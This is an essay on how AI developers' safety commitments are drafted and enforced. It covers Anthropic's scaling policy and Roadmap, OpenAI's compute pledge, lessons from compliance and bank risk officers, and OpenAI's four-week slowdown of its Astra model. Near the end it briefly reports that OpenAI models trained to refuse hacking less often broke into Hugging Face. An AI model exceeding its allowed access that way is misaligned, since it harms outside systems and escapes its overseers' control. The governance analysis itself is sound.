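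Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because it promises only to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. Williams and Freund are more favorable. They think an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, and they value the new information about internal models. But they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggest it could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve releases above a certain level of capability.

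METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of the February 2026 report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section didn't adequately support this conclusion. An advocate inside the company can use a finding like this to ask for better evidence next time, which would be much harder if the company had kept its assessment internal.

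### A threshold that is hard to define

Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research show how difficult it is to write a commitment that staff can apply. In 2025, its policy had one threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher and a higher one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only one for acceleration.

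Version 3.4 sets the threshold at double the usual rate of progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer doubles its rate of progress by achieving an 81-fold gain in one year. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

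Even with a number in the text, experts could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July 2026 models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

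On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It was still "evaluating the implications". Including expectations in the trigger made sense, because by the time a speedup can be measured, the research has already happened. But forecasts are even harder for an employee to challenge than measurements.

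The policy lists what Anthropic will do at this threshold, including keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage, but it gives no dates. The separate Roadmap sets a target of January 1, 2027 for moving toward those records, so the company declared the threshold met before the safeguard was due. The policy doesn't require research to wait for the safeguards, except in the two situations that depend on competitors.

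A mismatch between two clauses could cause another dispute. Anthropic must get an outside review if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. The November announcement was about expected progress, and the company did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold. An employee who asks for the review could therefore be told that the duty hasn't started, even though Anthropic has declared the threshold met. Drafters should check that every duty attached to a trigger uses the same test.

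### Goals the company might have met anyway

Karnofsky concluded that a good forcing function has to be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A goal is ambitious if it demands more than the company would otherwise do. It is achievable if the people who would have to do the work think they can meet it. It is robustly beneficial if the company is unlikely to regret it, for instance by finding that the same effort would have reduced risk more elsewhere.

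By this test, the jailbreak goal was ambitious and proved achievable, though Karnofsky isn't certain it was the best use of the effort. The ASL-3 security goal was either not very ambitious or not achievable, depending on who was reading it. The highest thresholds were far from achievable. Karnofsky compares the new approach to running a five-kilometer race, which he would finish sooner by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

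One objection is that a company will call a goal achievable when it already plans to meet it. The people who judge what is feasible are often the ones who would have to give up time or money, so they have a strong reason to favor modest goals. Anthropic's first Roadmap goals provide some evidence for and against this objection. The table is based on the log that Anthropic keeps with its Roadmap and on the original wording in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

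| Goal | Original target | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; Anthropic then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Launch unconventional security projects | April 1, 2026 | Launched by April 2; the company later moved one project's first deadline from May 15 to September 30 |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers can | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |
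| Check training and behavior against Claude's Constitution, the company's statement of how its models should act | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, with less adversarial testing than Anthropic had intended |

The jailbreak goal is the best answer to the objection. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could match the hundreds of outsiders who took part in its bug bounty, a program that pays people to find weaknesses. It compared its automated system with the best human entries on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

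This was a hard goal when Anthropic set it, and the company met it almost three months early. However, AI improved quickly during 2026, which may have made the work much easier than expected. Anthropic might also have built the system even if it hadn't announced the goal.

The data-retention study supports the objection. Anthropic had been highly confident of finishing it, and afterward said that a new public goal wouldn't help because other internal processes would force the work to happen.

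Anthropic also postponed deadlines. It delayed the first phase of one security project by four and a half months, ten days before the phase was due, to put the staff on more urgent improvements. That may have been the right decision, and the public log at least records the change and the reason. A safety researcher could cite the log if postponements became a habit, but couldn't have used it to keep the staff on the project.

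How serious the objection is depends on why the work isn't happening. If several departments want a safeguard but have more urgent work, a modest public goal could bring it forward by months. If leaders think the safeguard costs too much, they won't describe it as achievable, so it won't go into the Roadmap. This is mostly the case for the most expensive protections, including a halt while defenses catch up. A Roadmap is a good way to organize work already agreed on, but a poor substitute for a promise that still applies when leaders would rather not keep it.

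Before the company publishes its goals, an advocate can guard against easy ones by asking how likely the company would be to meet each goal on time even if it didn't announce it. If everyone says 95%, the goal needs to be harder. It also helps to promise resources for the goal, as Williams and Freund recommend, because a company that assigns 20 people to a research goal and misses it has still done more than one that assigned nobody.

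Karnofsky accepts that his approach depends on companies having staff who take it seriously. At a company without such staff, flexible wording would leave very little to enforce. Nothing in version 3 ensures that a Risk Report or a Roadmap will be good. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and push the companies with weaker ones to improve them.

### OpenAI's 20% compute pledge

A pledge that gives a percentage is precise only if people can tell what it is a percentage of. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

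The wording left the amount unclear. "Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or it could include those it had ordered. OpenAI didn't publish the total, so outsiders couldn't work out what 20% of it was. The total was also fixed in July 2023, so if the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised share would be only 2% of the new total.

The timing was just as open. If the pledge came to 200 units of computing work (an invented figure), spreading it evenly over 48 months would give the team about 42 units in the first ten. But OpenAI could have provided nothing until the fourth year and still kept its word, so a researcher who was short of chips in 2024 could not have proved a breach. The pledge also did not name anyone responsible for delivering the computing power, require progress reports or provide for exceptions. It did not guarantee that the superalignment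 team would get the computing power, since it was promised to work on a problem rather than to a particular team.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have been unhappy with the company. If they were right, a prominent public promise didn't get the team the resources it needed, even when one of OpenAI's founders co-led it.

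The figure still gave former staff and reporters something to compare the team's treatment with, and the story would have been much weaker if OpenAI had promised only "substantial resources". But this helped only after the team was gone, when its members could no longer use the computing power.

### The compute pledge, redrafted

A better version of the pledge would let the team show within a few months that the company was falling behind. The percentages and dates in the draft below are invented, and a chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

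| Part | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|
| Trigger | This commitment applies in every calendar quarter from January 2027 to December 2030. |
| Required action | The company will offer the alignment team at least 20% of the chip-hours it uses that quarter for research and for training models. |
| Named owner | The head of computing must provide the chip-hours. The head of alignment will certify how many the team received. |
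| Deadline | The company will make up any shortfall by the end of the next quarter. |
| Duty to publish | Within 30 days of each quarter's end, the company will publish the percentage offered, the percentage used and the certificate. An outside auditor will check the records once a year. |
| Rule for exceptions | The board may reduce the share to 10% for one quarter after hearing from the head of alignment, and must publish its reasons within ten days. Any other change takes effect 90 days after publication. |

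The trigger is a calendar date, so no one has to decide whether a model has become dangerous before the team gets its chips. The required action is based on the company's current computing power rather than the amount it had on a past date, so the team's allocation grows with the company. The calculation excludes chips that serve customers because including them would make the pledge much more expensive, and a sudden rise in sales would increase what the company owed the team.

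With two named owners, the person who allocates the chips doesn't also certify that the team received enough. If the team got 12% in the first quarter, the head of alignment could put that figure in the certificate, and nobody could excuse the shortfall by saying the rest would arrive in 2030. Reporting a shortfall could still put the head of alignment in an awkward position with the chief executive, which is one reason for the outside audit.

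Percentages reveal less to competitors than totals would. If a finance director objects that even percentages are too sensitive and that no developer would disclose them, an advocate at another company can cite Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper proposes that developers share how they allocate computing power and includes a snapshot from inside Anthropic. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

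The required action is the clause most open to abuse. Managers could fill the quota by moving ordinary product research into the alignment team, so the auditor would need a written definition of alignment work. Because the team might also run pointless experiments to avoid losing its share, the draft requires the company to offer the chip-hours and to report separately how many the team used.

Karnofsky's test raises the more basic doubt that 20% could be the wrong amount. The team may not have enough good experiments to run, or may need engineers more than chips. The exceptions clause lets the board respond without letting it quietly make a temporary cut permanent. The 90-day notice stops leaders from rewriting the pledge in the week a large training run needs the chips.

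Leaders may well refuse to sign all of this. In that case the advocate should accept a lower percentage before giving up publication or the notice period. A company that promises 5% and reports it every quarter gives its alignment team something to enforce, and the team can ask for more once it has shown what it does with the first 5%.

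## Giving the commitment an office, a budget and stop authority

A company can name an owner for a commitment without giving that person any staff, money or right to refuse a launch. The sociologist Max Weber argued that executives who want to achieve a specialized goal must appoint specialists and give them authority. Otherwise the goal falls to managers who already have sales targets and deadlines, and they will usually attend to those first.

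### Assigned responsibility compared with training

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, tested this idea on programs meant to bring more women and black employees into management. They studied 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002, using the workforce reports that employers file with the government each year and a survey of when each workplace had started each program.

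Three of the seven programs made someone responsible for progress: affirmative action plans, committees drawn from several departments, and full-time diversity staff. Training and performance evaluations were meant to change how managers behaved, and networking and mentoring programs to help employees who lacked contacts. The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after a workplace adopted a program.

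| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
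| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

Only committees and full-time staff were followed by gains for all three groups. The gains were small in absolute terms. At the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4% of managers to an estimated 1.8%. The data group almost all ranks of manager together, so they can't show whether anyone reached the top.

Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, so their results can't be explained by employers with committees having always cared more about diversity. They got similar results among only the employers that eventually adopted a given program. But an employer could still have appointed diversity staff in the same year its chief executive became serious about diversity.

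Having a person or committee responsible also seemed to improve the other programs. Where there was one, training had better results for white women, networking for black men, and mentoring for black women.

The study also includes a rough test of external commitments. Employers that signed federal contracts accepted affirmative action duties, but none of the three groups made gains after the signing. When the government reviewed an employer's compliance, the odds rose by about 8% for both white women and black men. This fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies keep promises better when regulators watch them.

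Late adopters did as well as early ones, unlike the utilities that joined Climate Challenge late. This is encouraging for an advocate whose company is the last to set up a safety office.

A goal may help an office even if the office never reaches it. Kalev and colleagues cite Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors, whose hiring goals were wildly optimistic. Almost none met their goals, but the goals still had a positive effect on hiring. In Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic, however, people lose their sense of urgency when a goal looks impossible. The difference may be that a contractor could make some progress by hiring one more person, while a partial defense against a foreign government may give no protection.

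Diversity staff could count managers every year and show each department how it was doing, but an AI safety office has no comparable number to use in defending its budget.

### Offices that serve the employer

Compliance officers have jobs because of a law, but the company that the law restrains pays their salaries. Managers may stop cooperating with them if they interpret the law strictly. A looser interpretation preserves their access to managers but leaves them with less to offer the employees the law was meant to protect.

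Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991) interviewed staff who handled discrimination complaints inside companies. An employer can't forbid employees to take a complaint to court or a government agency, but it can encourage them to use an internal procedure first. Supporters thought these procedures could solve a wider range of problems than courts could, while critics thought the procedures undermined employees' legal rights.

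The officers saw a fair resolution as the goal, according to *From the Editor*, a journal's introduction to the research. But the employee lost control of the dispute, and the process was not fully two-sided. Compliance often produced smooth employee relations rather than equal opportunity.

A well-meaning AI safety office could settle a complaint without the board learning of the underlying problem. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards fail in one language. The office persuades the product team to add a warning, thanks the evaluator and closes the case, but nobody tells the board that the safeguards failed.

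Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers some protection against this. Staff can report a possible breach to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the options must include at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of these reports, including those the company could not substantiate. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a procedure that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which helps someone who is unsure and doesn't want to accuse a colleague.

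An office that outlasts the pressure that created it may also change its purpose. Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* describes how antidiscrimination programs survived the Reagan administration's cuts in enforcement by becoming diversity management. If regulators lose interest in AI, a safety office may survive by taking on a purpose its founders would not have wanted.

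### Risk officers at banks

Creating an office for a commitment can go wrong, as it did at American banks. After a series of financial scandals, the government introduced rules in the early 2000s to limit risk-taking. Many banks responded by promoting a risk expert to chief risk officer, an executive position, partly to show that they were taking risk seriously.

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin tracked the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a loan. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked at the time, banks with a chief risk officer made substantially more use of the riskiest kinds: credit derivatives, swaps and options traded outside an exchange. They did not use older and safer kinds, such as futures,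 any more than other banks did.

JPMorgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and its credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between then and the crash of 2008. The whole market boomed in those years, so the comparison between banks is better evidence than any one bank's growth.

Pernell and her colleagues offer two explanations. One is that risk managers had begun to present themselves as people who could increase profits, after losing influence during the calm 1990s, when few executives feared a disaster. By the time banks promoted them, they wanted the best return for a given amount of risk. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that they saw derivatives as tools to "bring risk up to the edge of allowable limits".

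The other explanation is that appointing a risk officer made everyone else less careful. Managers in other departments could assume that someone senior was handling risk, so they had less reason to police themselves. Some of the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed made a similar assumption about other teams.

Other research points the opposite way. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the 74 largest publicly listed bank holding companies and built an index of the strength of each one's risk management. The index included whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether directors on the risk committee had banking experience, and how often the committee met.

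Banks that scored high in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives during the crisis. Between 2000 and 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's index was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in its tail risk, a measure of how badly its shares did on the market's worst days. The researchers tried to account for the possibility that cautious banks choose both strong risk officers and safe investments, but it is hard to rule out.

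*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used a better method to separate cause from effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The researchers compared banks that had to add a committee or officer with banks that already had them, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.

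Neither the committee nor the chief risk officer had a significant effect on risk, though one of the two methods gave weak evidence that the officer increased it. Banks as a whole became less risky after the law passed, so a bank that had just set up a committee could easily have credited the committee for its own drop in risk.

These studies measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief lending or compliance officer with company-wide duties as a risk officer, so every bank in their sample had one by 2008. Their result is therefore mostly about how much power risk managers had, while the Dodd-Frank study is about whether the position existed. Even a bank with both a risk committee and a chief risk officer can make a terrible mistake, as JPMorgan did when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012 (Bank Director, *Do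 Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012).

The White House accord commits six AI companies to an internal monitoring team and a board-level review committee, which resemble the bodies that Dodd-Frank required. The bank research gives little reason to expect that creating these bodies will reduce risk by itself. An advocate should try to influence who runs them, what those people earn compared with the head of product, and how often the committee meets. The job description also matters, because a safety chief whose bonus depends on "enabling responsible launches" has much the same incentive as a risk officer who promises better returns.

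### Privacy officers

Privacy officers at American companies reported a better experience. The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders in the field. American privacy law looked weak on paper, with different rules for different industries and no general privacy statute. Yet the officers had become influential, and several had direct access to senior executives.

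The officers attributed much of this to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. Nobody could be certain what the commission would consider unfair next, so companies needed someone to follow its cases and make an informed guess. Laws that made companies tell customers about data breaches also helped, because each breach at a competitor gave the officer a new example to show the board.

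Detailed rules might have given the officers less influence, because a junior employee with a checklist can follow them. Dobbin and Sutton found the same mechanism behind the spread of personnel offices. But Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with a reputation for success, and officers who had failed might have called the same law useless.

The uncertainty worked only because the commission brought cases. The EU code of practice commits companies to "appropriate resources" without defining the term. This gives staff at AI companies a similar opportunity, but only if the European Commission eventually tells some company that its resources were inadequate.

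### Ethics owners at technology companies

In the late 2010s, technology companies began hiring people to take charge of ethics. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people in these jobs and called them "ethics owners". Their study, *Owning Ethics* (2019), found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that talented engineers can work out ethical questions for themselves, that a technical tool can fix most problems, and that a company can do only as much good as the market allows.

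An ethics owner who accepts these beliefs can get a lot done, such as writing a checklist that engineers will use or building a tool that measures bias. Arguing that a product should not exist is harder, because that conclusion is hard to reconcile with any of the three beliefs. As a result, people hired to question how the company works can end up helping it run more smoothly.

Ali and colleagues found in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that the job also carries personal risks. Ethics workers struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches, and they had trouble expressing their work in the metrics those companies used to reward employees. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. Employees who raised problems under these conditions risked their reputations, and those from marginalized backgrounds risked the most.

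A formal office can move some of this risk from a person to a position. If a policy requires the safety officer's signature before a launch, an officer who refuses to sign is doing the job. A researcher who makes the same objection without an official role is choosing to hold up the launch, and may be criticized for it at the next performance review. The protection is incomplete, because a chief executive who dislikes the refusal can often appoint a different officer.

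### Money for the office

The federal affirmative action rules in force in 2005 required contractors to give the officer in charge "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management". AI companies' promises are less specific about money. Anthropic's policy makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but gives no figure and does not let the officer set a budget. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 makes the company's leadership responsible for resourcing the work.

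The authority to stop a launch is much less useful without a budget for testing. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing one model takes 4,000 chip-hours, the company releases a model every month, and the safety office gets 24,000 chip-hours a year. The office can test six of the 12 models. It must either approve each of the others untested or block it without evidence. If it blocks all six, executives will soon conclude that the office is the problem.

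The office should ask the board to approve a budget that grows with the number of models. If the head of product pays for the tests, the office depends on the person it may have to refuse. A board-approved budget can still shrink in a bad year, but then the directors have to make the cut themselves.

### What it means to be able to stop a model

A company can give an office stop authority by requiring its approval for a launch or by letting it object to one. These look alike, but they have different results when the office is busy or unsure. If the office must approve, the model stays unreleased until someone has reviewed it. If the office may only object, the launch goes ahead unless staff find a problem, write it up and persuade someone before a date the product team has chosen.

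It also matters who can overrule the office and whether they must record doing so. The table compares the main bodies at three AI developers. It is based on Anthropic's July 2026 policy and 2023 description of its trust; OpenAI's 2025 framework and the conditions two attorneys general set for the company; and Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework.

| Body | Who appoints it | Whom it reports to | What it can stop | Who can overrule it |
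|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Shares decisions with the board and the trust | Development and deployment, by withholding approval | No rule for a disagreement with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | No one at the company | Approval of some Risk Reports; the choice of outside reviewers | The board can change the policy; a large majority of shareholders can change the trust |
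| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership | Nothing; it makes recommendations | The chief executive or a delegate |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | Any model release | The nonprofit's board could change its members or powers |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Not specified | Not specified | Approval of the plan for a model that reaches a warning level | Not specified |

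### Anthropic's officer and trust

The Responsible Scaling Officer has the broadest job of any individual in the table. The officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and proposes changes to it together with the chief executive. The officer also reviews major contracts to see whether they fit the policy. This is useful because it gives someone a chance to object before the sales team promises a customer something the company shouldn't deliver.

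For each Risk Report, the chief executive and the officer "make the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two disagree. The officer has a veto if both must agree, but is a senior adviser if the chief executive has the last word. An advocate at Anthropic would benefit from having this settled before an argument about a particular model.

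Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the role in October 2024. Ellul and Yerramilli's results suggest that someone so senior is more likely to be heard than a compliance manager several levels down. But a research chief in this role also has to judge whether his own research should stop. The bank risk officers were also senior, and in Pernell's account their seniority made their enthusiasm for derivatives more dangerous.

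The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the company's commercial interests. In 2023 Anthropic described it as five people with no financial stake in the company, who choose their own successors and would eventually elect a majority of the board. The scaling policy normally requires the company only to inform the trust. But both the trust and the board must approve the report when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little risk because other developers' models are already dangerous.

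The veto is well placed, because competition is the excuse a company under pressure is most likely to use. But the policy does not name who decides whether the competition argument played "a major role". A drafter who wanted to avoid involving the trust could give more space to the other arguments.

Since April 2026 the trust has also had the power to approve the outside experts who review Risk Reports and to demand reviews that the policy would not otherwise require. The company must brief the trust regularly. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so directors could remove these powers over the trustees' objections. The trustees' main protection against this is their influence over who sits on the board.

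About once a year, Anthropic must also hire an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't judge whether the company's decisions were good, so a safety researcher could use the review to prove that the officer never signed something, but not that the officer was wrong to sign.

### OpenAI's two bodies and the attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of senior safety staff. Under the 2025 framework, it judges whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept it. The group helps an advocate by turning one team's objection into a formal recommendation, which leaders have to reject if they want to go ahead.

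The Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and it has the strongest stop authority in the table. The conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set in October 2025 confirm its power to halt a release. The committee can also order the company to take specific precautions. Safety staff may find that more useful than a complete halt, because a committee that could only approve or halt a release would hesitate to halt one over a problem that takes two weeks to fix.

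Delaware's conditions deal mainly with independence. The committee has to remain part of the nonprofit, not the company it oversees, and its chair can't sit on the company's board. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board.

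If most of the nonprofit's directors also serve on the company's board, they will mostly be overseeing themselves. The attorneys general tried to compensate for this by requiring the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

This rule gives safety staff an unusual argument. A director at an ordinary company can reject a safety measure because the delay would cost too much, but an OpenAI director who did so for that reason would be breaking a condition of the restructuring. A director worried about money could still say that falling behind less careful rivals would harm the mission, and an outsider would struggle to prove that this was not the real reason.

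The committee has no publicly known staff of its own. Delaware's conditions give the nonprofit access to the company's employees and research, so the committee could borrow some evaluators, but they would still depend on the company for pay and promotions. A part-time committee also sees mostly what managers choose to show it, so it matters that the chair receives the same information as the company's directors.

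### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's framework relies on groups of senior staff. It sets warning levels below each capability threshold. When one of Google's models reaches a warning level, the company prepares a response plan, which an appropriate governance body must review and approve. The framework's examples of such bodies are DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council elsewhere in Google. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has led the AGI Safety Council.

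An approval requirement is better for safety staff than a right to object because it puts the burden on whoever wants to proceed. But the framework leaves the choice of council open, so if one council is known to be stricter, a product team has a reason to take its plan to another. None of the three councils is independent of Google in the way Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's nonprofit are meant to be independent of those companies.

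An advocate at Google DeepMind could therefore ask for a written rule that one named council must approve the plan and that any executive who overrules the council must record the reason. Neither requirement would need a new body or much money. The second would be harder to get, because an executive who signs a reason for overruling a safety council can expect to be confronted with it if something goes wrong.

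## Invoking the commitment when a launch or training run is at stake

The authority to stop a launch has little effect unless someone gives the person who holds it a good reason to use it. Often this is an evaluator or security engineer who has seen a worrying test result and can't stop the launch alone, but can show that the company has already promised how it would respond to such a result.

### From a test result to a decision

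An advocate who wants to invoke a commitment has five things to do:

1. Establish that the model or launch meets the trigger, by setting the evidence next to the exact wording of the clause.
2. Put the finding in writing, with a date and an honest account of the doubts.
3. Take it to the person with stop authority.
4. Offer a way to comply, with an estimate of how long it will take.
5. Get the decision recorded, along with who made it and why.

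A manager who wants to go ahead will usually say that the evidence isn't conclusive, so it matters how much evidence the commitment requires before it applies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached, or are "forecasted to reach", its Critical level. An evaluator there can therefore ask for precautions before anyone has proved that a model has reached that level. But the framework leaves the final rating to "holistic judgment", so a skeptical executive can still dispute it.

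A written finding is harder to dismiss than a remark in a meeting. A useful one might read, with invented details: "On Tuesday the model broke into six of our ten test systems without help. The framework treats this ability as Critical. We recommend pausing runs that can reach the internet until the new test environment is ready, which security expects to take nine days." To reject the recommendation, the manager has to dispute the test result, the framework clause or the nine-day delay. If the evaluator had written only "I'm not comfortable with this model", the manager could have sympathized and continued the runs.

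At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. Employees outside the testing teams can report a possible breach and ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't block a launch by delaying its review, because the Preparedness Framework lets company leaders decide without it. Safety staff therefore have to get their findings to the chief executive or a delegate before the launch date. The group can review a report urgently when a severe risk develops quickly.

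An advocate who proposes a way to comply makes it easier for leaders to keep the commitment. OpenAI's framework encourages this by telling its Safety Advisory Group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. Leaders may treat the first proposal as the most they have to do, so the advocate should propose at least what the clause requires.

OpenAI's framework also commits the company to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. This record is most useful when the advocate loses, because nobody can then claim to be surprised if the same danger appears in the next model.

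### Four weeks in the development of Astra

The best-documented use of a safety framework to slow down a model took place at OpenAI in August 2026, a few weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. Right after the break-in, the company stopped using its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then determined which runs could safely resume, reviewing them one at a time.

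In the first week of August, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

Late on August 6, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

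OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It wrote that it could not "rule out" that Astra had Critical capability, a much weaker claim than saying that it did. It still paused all Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

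The large run restarted on August 28. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, four weeks after the original finding.

### What the framework required

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. On a strict reading, all work to develop Astra should have stopped until then. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls.

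OpenAI can reasonably reply that the controls it announced on August 7 were the new standards, and that it hadn't yet confirmed the rating. But the framework gave detailed examples of safeguards only for the level below Critical. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model became Critical, and it was still working on the rewrite on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An employee who wanted a complete halt and a manager who thought a partial one was enough could therefore both have made a good case from the text.

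The framework also wasn't the only reason to slow down. The table separates OpenAI's main steps by the cause that fits each one best.

| Step | Date | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stop research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Right after the break-in | The Hugging Face incident |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Probably by August 4 | The Hugging Face incident |
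| Pause Astra work that doesn't meet stricter controls | August 7 | The Critical finding |
| Monitor all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and evaluation | August 7 | The Critical finding |
| Hold back the largest training run | Until August 28 | Both |
| Limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | September | The Critical rating |

The two-week pause attracted the most attention, but the framework probably had little to do with it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing, and that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused after the break-in to strengthen its training systems.

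The dates support the later account. If the pause was over when OpenAI announced it on August 18, as the wording suggests, it began no later than August 4, at least two days before the company reached its finding about Astra.

There is better evidence that the framework caused the steps taken on August 7. OpenAI said the wider monitoring began with the finding, and it gave Astra's possible Critical rating as its reason for the strictest security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model, also describes two rounds of controls, one after the break-in and another after the finding. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it keeps its promises.

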